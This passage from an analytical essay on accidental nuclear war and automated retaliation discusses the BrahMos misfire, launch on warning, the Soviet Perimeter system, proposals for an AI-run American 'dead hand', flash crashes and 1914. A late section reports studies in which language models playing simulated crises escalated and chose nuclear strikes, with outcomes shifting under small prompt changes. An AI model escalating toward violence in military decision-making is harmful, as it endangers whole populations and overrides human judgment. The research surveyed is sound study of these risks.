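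India changed its explanation of the cause. It first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, in a statement quoted by Janes. In August 2022 the air force said an inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. The inquiry had examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. In 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box while a convoy carried the launcher, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. One of the dismissed officers went to court, saying the air force had blamed him unfairly.

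A plugged-in connector should not be enough to fire a missile, so at least one other safeguard must have failed or been missing. Sagan complained that American officials had blamed a cheap chip to avoid harder questions about their warning system, and blaming three officers could also leave harder questions unasked.

Some Pakistanis did not accept that the launch was an accident. Udayavani's *Pakistan rejects India’s response to accidental missile launch; demands joint probe* reports that the foreign minister called India's explanation irresponsible and demanded a joint investigation. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, rules out an accident and thinks deliberate targeting most likely. That seems improbable, because India had little to gain from hitting private property with an unarmed missile and embarrassing itself. But Kazmi is a specialist who was writing two years later, with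 an inquiry and three dismissals on the record. An officer with five minutes to decide and no call from India would have had much more reason to believe it was an attack.

Relations between India and Pakistan were fairly calm in March 2022. Three years earlier, Indian aircraft had bombed a target in Pakistan, and Pakistan had shot down an Indian fighter the next day. If the same missile had arrived that week, Pakistan would have been expecting another strike.

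### Whether the United States depends on launch on warning

US officials say they keep launch on warning as an option but do not depend on it. Critics argue that US war plans have depended on it in practice. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes this criticism as an accusation that the United States has a "de facto" policy of launching on warning.

American planners marked enemy missile bases, airfields and command centres for rapid destruction from early in the Cold War (National Security Archive, 2019). Silo missiles suited this job because they were fast and accurate, but many would not survive a Soviet first strike. Critics argue that a plan that needs those missiles quickly puts pressure on the president to launch before the enemy's warheads land.

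Chambers and colleagues answer that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning for deterrence. Submarines on patrol would survive, so a president who waited could still retaliate. Only a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed would create strong pressure to fire the silo missiles, and they think such an attack is extremely unlikely. They add that people recognized every past US false warning as false before it reached the president for a decision.

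The Congressional Research Service reports both positions without choosing between them. It says prompt launch may have dominated Cold War planning but may no longer do so, because later reviews added other options. The plans are secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

According to Chambers and colleagues, the United States could still retaliate if it gave up launch on warning, but Russia would be less uncertain about whether it might launch before an attack landed. They argue that this uncertainty helps deter Russia, whose leaders are less likely to attempt a disarming strike if they know that an American president has minutes to consider firing hundreds of missiles in return.

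That creates a problem for the reassurance about false alarms. Russian leaders are supposed to believe that a president might launch within minutes, while Americans are supposed to believe that he almost certainly wouldn't. A small chance of launching could satisfy both, since even a 5% risk of losing hundreds of targets might deter an attack. But a convincing false warning looks the same to a president as a real one, so if he would launch in 5% of real attacks, he would also launch in about 5% of convincing false alarms.

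Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option and making false alarms rarer. This is reasonable if very few false warnings reach a president, and the American record so far supports it. But it relies for the last safeguard on a president who has probably rehearsed the decision at most once or twice. George W. Bush opposed the option when he was running for president in 2000. In a speech quoted by the National Security Archive, he called the ability to launch within minutes of a warning an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War and a possible cause of accidental launch, but the missiles stayed on alert throughout his two terms.

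## Retaliation made automatic on purpose

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning partly so that Russian leaders can't rule it out, but a president would still have to give the order. A state could make the threat more credible by arranging for retaliation that nobody has to order or can stop. The Soviet Union built at least part of such a system in the 1980s, and two American strategists have argued since 2019 that the United States needs one.

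### Why a state might give up the choice

If a nuclear attack killed a country's leaders and destroyed its largest cities, the surviving officers could retaliate, but that would not bring anyone back and might provoke a second attack. An enemy who expects them to reason this way may decide that the threat of retaliation is a bluff. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can make a threat more believable, even one that would be irrational to carry out, by limiting their own freedom to back out.

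The strategist Herman Kahn illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Kahn pointed out that this fails if the other driver isn't watching, or has thrown out his own wheel.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic nuclear retaliation, a "Doomsday Machine" whose computer would destroy all human life if its sensors detected a set number of nuclear explosions on American soil. He thought the machine would frighten and persuade an enemy, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

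Schelling also described a milder method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, and the enemy may back down to avoid the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that the usual steps, such as putting missiles on high alert or letting junior commanders launch them, still leave the final choice to a person. Using a computer would leave that person less choice.

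For the commitment to work, the enemy must know about the device and believe that it is switched on and that nobody will override it. The device must also never fire in error. An enemy who would gain *G* from attacking, and lose *L* if the device fired, has reason to hold back if:

(*p* − *f*) × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the device fires after an attack and *f* is the chance that it fires without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human leaders would retaliate 60% of the time and never by mistake, so *p* − *f* is 0.6. A device that always retaliates, but has a 10% chance of firing by mistake, raises the difference to 0.9 and deters better. If its chance of firing by mistake is 50%, the difference drops to 0.5, and it deters worse than the people did. An enemy gains little by holding back if the missiles may come anyway.

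A false alarm also defeats the purpose of the device, which is to deter other countries from attacking. It could trigger retaliation and destroy a country that never decided to attack.

The device therefore makes nuclear war less likely only if it prevents more attacks than it starts. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the device halves it, the device must fire in error less than once every 2,000 years on average. If leaders switch it on only for a month-long crisis with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, and it again halves that chance, its chance of firing in error that month need only be below 1 in 200. This is a good reason to leave the device off in peacetime, although errors may also be more likely in a crisis.

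### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. American presidents faced a similar danger and gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, according to Blair (2014). Soviet leaders would not delegate that authority in advance, because their political system depended on central control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

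The fullest accounts come from Blair, the journalist David Hoffman, the Russian nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, combines several of them, and Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how Perimeter fitted into the wider launch procedure. Together they give roughly this sequence:

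1. **Activation.** In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. In a crisis or after a warning, the leadership could send a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible. It also authorised a reserve command post to order one if certain conditions were met.
2. **Signs of an explosion.** Sensors looked for the light, radioactivity, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
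3. **Loss of contact.** The system checked its links to the leadership and the General Staff. If they still worked, the decision stayed with the people at the other end.
4. **Duty officers.** If the links were dead, authority passed to officers in a protected bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** On the officers' order, rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads would take off and broadcast launch orders directly to the missile silos, bypassing every command post in between.

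Leaders could send the preliminary command on weaker evidence than a launch would need, because it was not an order to fire. Sending it probably required the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to agree. According to HFUnderground's wiki entry *Dead Hand System*, the system would stand down if between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack while the links still worked.

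Accounts differ on who was in the bunker. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* puts three duty officers there, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. Barrett suggests that a defence official might have moved in at the start of a crisis.

The false alarms of 1980 would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because nothing had exploded and the telephones worked. But a single explosion could meet both of the main conditions. Barrett imagines terrorists detonating a nuclear weapon near Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The blast would set off the sensors and could also cut the links to headquarters. The officer in the bunker would then see the signs of an American attack and have no way to learn who was responsible.

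Barrett also considers meteors, since about one a year explodes somewhere in the atmosphere with at least the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. In 1990 US satellites initially registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion. The risk is tiny, though. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around Moscow covers about 1/16,000 of the earth's surface, so an explosion of that size would occur above it about once in 16,000 years. The explosion would also have to coincide with a crisis and a communications failure.

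### How automatic it was

Podvig's evidence suggests that the Soviet system was less automatic than Blair's 2014 description of it as "automated retaliation". Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode in which the reserve command post would order a launch as soon as the conditions were met, possibly without anyone's approval. They would have switched this mode on in a period of high tension and told the United States about it, to discourage a strike on the leadership. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support among Soviet leaders, and the system never operated that way.

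Part of the disagreement comes from the name. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command rockets, which send an order, and "Dead Hand" for the arrangement in which the order might be automatic. A country can have the rockets without the automatic order. Barrett writes that Western analysts also disagreed about how much of the system the Soviet Union had deployed.

Podvig's version is better supported because it draws on Soviet documents and Yarynich's inside knowledge. But he cautions that the surviving record is fragmentary and that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the bunker had.

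The officers in Perimeter's bunker were humans in the loop, but they could hardly have checked anything. Unlike the American officers of 1979 and 1980, they would have had little to go on except the system's own report that a bomb had gone off and headquarters had stopped answering. They would also have had a checklist, according to Thompson's (2009) article in Wired. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

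By Schelling's logic, that answer weakens the threat, because an attacker might hope that the officer would refuse. But the officer's freedom to refuse is also the last protection against an error, and a designer cannot remove it for real orders without also removing it for mistaken ones.

The system's current state is uncertain. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). About ten years later Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said that it was working and had even been improved, but he did not explain what he meant by either claim (Warrior Maven, *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*). The retired general's assurance is weak evidence, because Russia benefits if other countries believe that Perimeter works.

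### Whether it helped leaders to wait

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to frighten the United States. Barrett suggests that its main audience was the Soviet military. Generals who trusted the system would have less reason to demand a first strike or a launch on warning, because the country could retaliate even after losing its leaders. Thompson heard the same from two insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov. In a passage quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

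The reasoning is sound within limits. If a reliable backup makes waiting only a hundredth as harmful as a mistaken war, a leader should wait until he is about 99% sure of an attack. He might not be that sure until the missiles have either landed or failed to arrive.

But Perimeter could send orders only to missiles that survived. Yesin said that by the time it worked "we will have little left". A commander who shared that view could trust Perimeter completely and still want to launch before the missiles were destroyed. How much he wanted to would depend on how many surviving missiles he thought were enough. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that those would destroy 80 targets in the United States.

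It is also hard to tell whether Perimeter changed what Soviet leaders planned to do. Blair says they adopted launch on warning as well. Podvig says they could have launched on warning but planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory, partly because their radars detected missiles too late. If Podvig is right, they had chosen to wait by about 1970, long before Perimeter entered service, so the system may have supported that choice but did not cause it. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, which suggests that Perimeter has not led Russia's leaders to rule out launching before those missiles land.

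Much of the benefit may not have required automation. A leader can wait if he is confident that someone will survive to give an order and that it will reach the missiles. Deep bunkers and command rockets provide that confidence even if people make every decision.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, want automation for a different reason. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argue that new weapons may leave a president too little time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles could destroy command links before anyone detected them.

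They considered three other remedies and found problems with each. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive an attack, for example by moving missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they thought contrary to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, to put them under the same time pressure and push them into arms control, but the plan would fail if even one country refused to negotiate.

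Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They admitted that AI often fails, and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it millions of times, the way a program learned the board game Go.

They described the system in more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the president would work through many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Soviet officials had discussed making almost the same announcement in the 1980s.

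Perimeter needed nuclear explosions to set it off, while the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's American system would respond to incoming weapons. It would therefore be automatic launch on warning, and would remove the option of waiting that Perimeter was supposed to protect. It would also do nothing about missiles too stealthy for the sensors to detect, which are part of the threat Lowther and McGiffin describe.

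Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reply in their later article that AI would have no decision-making authority, since the president would have chosen the responses. But the system would still decide whether an attack calling for one of those responses was happening, which is the judgement that went wrong in every false alarm.

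To prevent mistakes, they would have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and call in a person if any disagreed. If three algorithms each err once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a billion cases. But if the data are false once in 10,000 cases, and realistic enough to fool all three, the combined error rate cannot fall below 1 in 10,000. The simulated attack of November 1979 was false data of this kind.

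Lowther and McGiffin are more convincing when they criticise how little presidents practise the decision, since thinking it through in peacetime could only help. But manual mode, or simply more rehearsal, would provide that benefit without letting a machine launch anything.

Other specialists have objected that the idea is vague. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, wanted people to debate specific technical uses instead of dismissing the whole idea with "that's crazy" or describing an automated response system only loosely.

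Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, makes a more basic objection in the journal Survival, according to RTVI. He argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which require people. His main historical example is weaker than he suggests. He claims that if Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as real, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, but in Podvig's account they would normally have waited for explosions before launching.

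Orlando also concludes that automated launch decisions would bring nuclear powers no security benefit, yet he concedes that attackers may hold back if they suspect that retaliation is automatic. Both claims can be true if suspicion alone is enough to deter an attack, because a country could then leave its enemies uncertain without building an automatic system that might launch by mistake.

### A survey of the British public and members of parliament

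Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating an offensive nuclear threat would make it more convincing. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

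The experiment was run three times. The second and third runs left out a sentence saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the contrast between the two versions of the threat. Each member of the public read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
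|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% for both threats) |
| Support for intervening | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses them by mistake | Up about 13 points | Up | No significant change |

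In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when a human controlled it. But between 42% and 47% supported intervening in each case.

The results only partly support the commitment argument, which predicts that people will back down because they find the threat more believable. The MPs became less willing to intervene, but they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The nine-point change also represents only about ten of the 117 MPs.

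In the first public survey, the difficulty is that automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use about as much if NATO stayed out as if it intervened. In the earlier formula, *p* and *f* rose together, so staying out offered no more protection than before. Respondents may have turned against intervening because the whole situation seemed more dangerous, or because they assumed Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down.

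In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz summarised their findings, saying automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Both effects were clear only in the first survey. In their research paper, they more accurately call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

Everyone in the experiment was also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. In a real crisis, that would be among the hardest things to establish, because a government could announce such a system and secretly keep an override. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a commitment they have been told is real, but not whether a state could convince anyone that it is real.

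Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what a government would do. Most MPs don't make decisions about war, and those who do would have allies, military advice and secret intelligence to consider. The survey also didn't cover whether a leader would hand a launch decision to a machine. The best evidence on that comes from the Soviet leaders. They feared losing the ability to retaliate, and officials proposed an automatic mode, but by Podvig's account the leaders would not adopt it.

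## Automatic responses that set each other off

Two automatic systems can escalate a crisis even if neither malfunctions. Suppose one force's system detects unusual flights and switches on its targeting radars. An attacker would also need those radars, so when the rival's system correctly detects them, it moves missile launchers out of their shelters. The first force's satellites then correctly detect the launchers. Both steps were defensive, but each side now has stronger evidence of an attack than before.

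The checks that caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would not help here, because a second sensor would confirm the launchers' reported positions. The mistake is about why the launchers moved, which radar cannot detect.

### A two-minute exchange

In a hypothetical example, two forces, North and South, each have a system that detects the other's latest step and responds to it within 20 seconds.

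| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | North mistakes a flock of birds for drones and switches on its targeting radars |
| 20 | South detects the radars and jams them |
| 40 | North treats the jamming as cover for an attack and moves its launchers out of their shelters |
| 60 | South detects the launchers and sends armed drones towards them |
| 80 | North shoots down the drones |
| 100 | South fires at the batteries that shot them down |
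| 120 | A North officer's order to stop takes effect |

The officer started work the moment North's radars came on, but needed two minutes to find out what had happened, get permission and send the order. By then the two forces had taken six steps, and North had fired the first shots 40 seconds earlier. If each response had taken 40 seconds instead of 20, the order would have taken effect 40 seconds before the first shots.

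The delays may also shrink as the exchange goes on, because a force at high readiness has less left to prepare. If the first response takes 20 seconds and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the total time can never exceed:

20 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 100 seconds

However many steps the two systems have available, they would run through all of them before the officer's two minutes were up.

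Some exchanges die out instead of escalating. Suppose North answers each of South's steps with one *a* times as forceful, and South answers each of North's with one *b* times as forceful. The exchange grows if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and fades if it is less. If *a* is 1.5, South can make the exchange fade by keeping *b* below two-thirds, but then each of its responses must be weaker than the step it answers. North's engineers can't calculate *a* × *b* if South keeps its settings secret, however often they test their own system.

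### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

In one well-documented case, automated trading programs set each other off. US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, after bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a fund's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The index was down about 4% for the day at 2:40 and almost 9% a few minutes later, according to slides from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) (2010). The two regulators' staffs published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

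The fund had told its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began selling them aggressively. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves.

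The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If the fast traders doubled the volume by trading with each other, it would try to sell 9,000, although no new buyers had appeared.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to a CFTC statement, it does this when it detects that one set of waiting orders could trigger another and push the price too far. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the regulators' report, quoted in Drum (2010). The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

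The timing makes it likely that the pause ended the fall by breaking the loop that automatic trading had created, though one case can't prove it. The market recovered while the largest seller was still selling, which suggests that buyers had needed a moment to come back. An automatic safeguard triggered the pause, and no person could have reacted quickly enough to do it at that moment.

The pause covered only the futures. At about 2:45 a second shortage of buyers began, in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices swung too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it removed buyers when they were most needed.

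Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. The regulators had found no market manipulation, but in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-Mini orders that day without meaning to carry them out. He pleaded guilty the next year. People still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but he could have made the fall worse only because other people's programs reacted to his orders.

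### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a US trading firm, Knight Capital, took about 45 minutes to stop a system that was sending faulty orders. The incident shows that people may be slow to stop a machine even when they can see something is wrong. It was not a case of mutual escalation, because only one firm's software was at fault.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a missed installation. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server ran the old program, which no longer detected when an order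 had been filled, so it kept trading.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning the fault to staff, who did not usually read such messages. As soon as trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up. Technicians then looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too.

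Most of the delay came from staff trying to understand the fault before they stopped the machine, not from automation bias. The SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router within five minutes would have limited the damage to about $50 million. Disconnecting is a harder decision for an air-defence commander, who may leave a city undefended by switching off a battery, than for a broker, who loses only some business.

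Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when it left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others had similar weaknesses. NORAD had responded in much the same way after test data caused its false alarm in 1979.

### What markets have that war lacks

In 2010 the exchange could halt all trading in the E-Mini at once, so no trader lost out by stopping first. Afterwards the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, cancelled more than 20,000 trades, according to FOW.

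No authority can halt both sides of a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards as an exchange can cancel trades. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off either side's weapons, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. States can agree on limits in advance, but each side still has to trust the other to keep them. In the invented example, North's officer could break the chain alone, but only by leaving South's last attack unanswered.

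A pause is also riskier in war. Traders could use the five seconds to reconsider prices, and most of them wanted the market to keep working. A military force could use a pause to reload or move its launchers, so its enemy might ignore the pause or attack just before it began.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

In 1914 each step took days instead of seconds, but some leaders still believed they could not stop. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilise only part of the Russian army, but his advisers persuaded him that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the plan for a full one, and he ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time to do so. Germany mobilised on 1 August, and its plan required an attack through Luxembourg and Belgium within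 days.

That evening Kaiser Wilhelm II received a misleading report that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of his general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The historian A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) is the best-known argument that the plans had trapped the leaders.

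Other historians put more weight on what the leaders wanted. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked a European war to gain power. In his essay *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Marc Trachtenberg argued that leaders in both Russia and Germany understood that general mobilisation would mean war, so they hadn't lost control of events when they ordered it.

The plans were also less rigid than Moltke claimed. Barbara Tuchman reports in *The Guns of August* (1962) that the general in charge of Germany's military railways later published a detailed argument that he could have turned most of the army east. In her account, a German company crossed into Luxembourg that evening before the Kaiser's order to halt reached it, and half an hour later a second party arrived by car to say there had been a mistake. The army could still stop, and it went ahead only after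 the Kaiser learned that the report about Britain was wrong.

Fischer and Trachtenberg better explain why the war began, but the plans help explain why it spread so fast. The year before, Moltke had dropped Germany's separate plan for a campaign in the east, so the Kaiser had no alternative ready when he asked for one. Moltke made that decision in peacetime, with plenty of time to consider it.

### Scharre's "flash war"

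Paul Scharre uses the 2010 crash as a model for what he calls a "flash war". In *Army of None* he argues that autonomous weapons from rival countries could interact in ways neither expected, and start or widen a war before people could step in. Rivals keep their software secret, so neither side can test how the two systems will behave together. Each side also has a reason to make its system faster than the other's, which leaves people less time to intervene.

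Sceptics reply that militaries have good reasons to keep control of escalation. A commander gains nothing from a weapon that starts battles he didn't choose. Fighting is slower than financial trading, because missiles take time to reach their targets and batteries run out of them. Leaders can also decide not to respond to a loss. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed too many people in return for an unmanned aircraft.

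Patriot shows that armies automate firing when seconds matter. But a battery that shoots only at incoming missiles gives the other side little to respond to. The risk is much greater if a system automatically attacks the place a missile came from, because the other side's system may treat that as a new attack.

The sceptics point out that no flash war has occurred, but this is weak evidence because few rivals have yet had autonomous weapons facing each other with permission to fire. The sceptics are more convincing when they doubt that a large war could run from beginning to end without a human decision. A smaller clash seems more plausible, in which machines exchange fire for a minute or two before leaders take over. Those leaders would still have a choice, but they would make it after losing people or equipment, and possibly without knowing who fired first.

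### War games between language models

Researchers have also let language models make the decisions in simulated crises. The models often escalate in some of these simulations, but the results depend heavily on the rules.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an influential early study by Rivera and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the five models it tested. In each game, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated unpredictably, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that developers had not trained on human ratings of its answers.

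In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Almost eliminating the randomness in its answers cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if a sentence or two of instruction can reduce escalation that much, a different sentence might increase it. The scores also don't show whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

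In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side made a nuclear threat or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

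Some of the escalation was accidental. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended. The other side saw a real attack, just as a force's sensors would detect one in an automatic exchange. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the games happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

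Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight appearances in games with a time limit. But the timed games also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The rules of these games rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Payne calls it alarming that no model chose one of the eight options for conceding. But a player that conceded would have lost territory and gained little in return, so the models may have been playing this game sensibly.

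In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play against each other. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers to the 76 crisis scenarios, but threatened nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. The two sides in one of Payne's games made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from differences in the rules, models and crises, and from each side's threats provoking the other.

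The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

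Games like these are weak evidence about the systems militaries use. A military would give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers would read the output before anyone acted on it. The games also have no real consequences, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than officials would be. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests theories of international relations on models but does not claim that the models behave like states.

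The unstable answers matter more to a military buyer than any one rate of escalation, because they show that a single reassuring test proves very little. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users have set it up. Testers would also need the rival's system to find out whether two such systems would escalate together, and they are unlikely to get it.

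## Ways to keep a sequence stoppable

Some safeguards against a mistaken launch help people discover an error sooner, and others give them more time to stop the response. Discovering the error may not be enough, as the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows. Officials knew within about two minutes that the alert was a mistake, but they took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

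### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill just as the day shift took over. Pretending to be US Pacific Command, the supervisor called them and played a recording about a missile attack. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which was not in the agency's script. Three warning officers heard it over a speakerphone. One later said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise".

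That officer was at the terminal that sends alerts. According to Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018), which reproduces preliminary findings by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), he chose the live alert from a menu that also listed tests. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked "yes". The same prompt appeared before tests, so it did not indicate that this message would go to the public.

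He believed a voice on the telephone, so this was not automation bias. But the aftermath shows how slowly an organisation can withdraw a warning it knows is false.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sent the alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounded the alarm |
| 8:09–8:10 | The agency told the governor and Pacific Command that there was no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancelled the alert |
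| 8:13–8:26 | Staff called county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the lines |
| 8:20 | The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27–8:31 | Staff chose a type of message for the correction and consulted federal officials |
| 8:31–8:45 | An official wrote and sent the correction |

The cancellation at 8:12 only stopped the alert from reaching more phones and stations. It did not recall messages already received or include a notice that people were safe. Similarly, an order to stop a nuclear launch could hold back the remaining missiles but not those already in flight.

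Staff spent the next fifteen minutes spreading the news by other means. The governor could not repost the agency's correction until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password. Staff then took about four minutes to choose a type of message and fourteen to write and send it.

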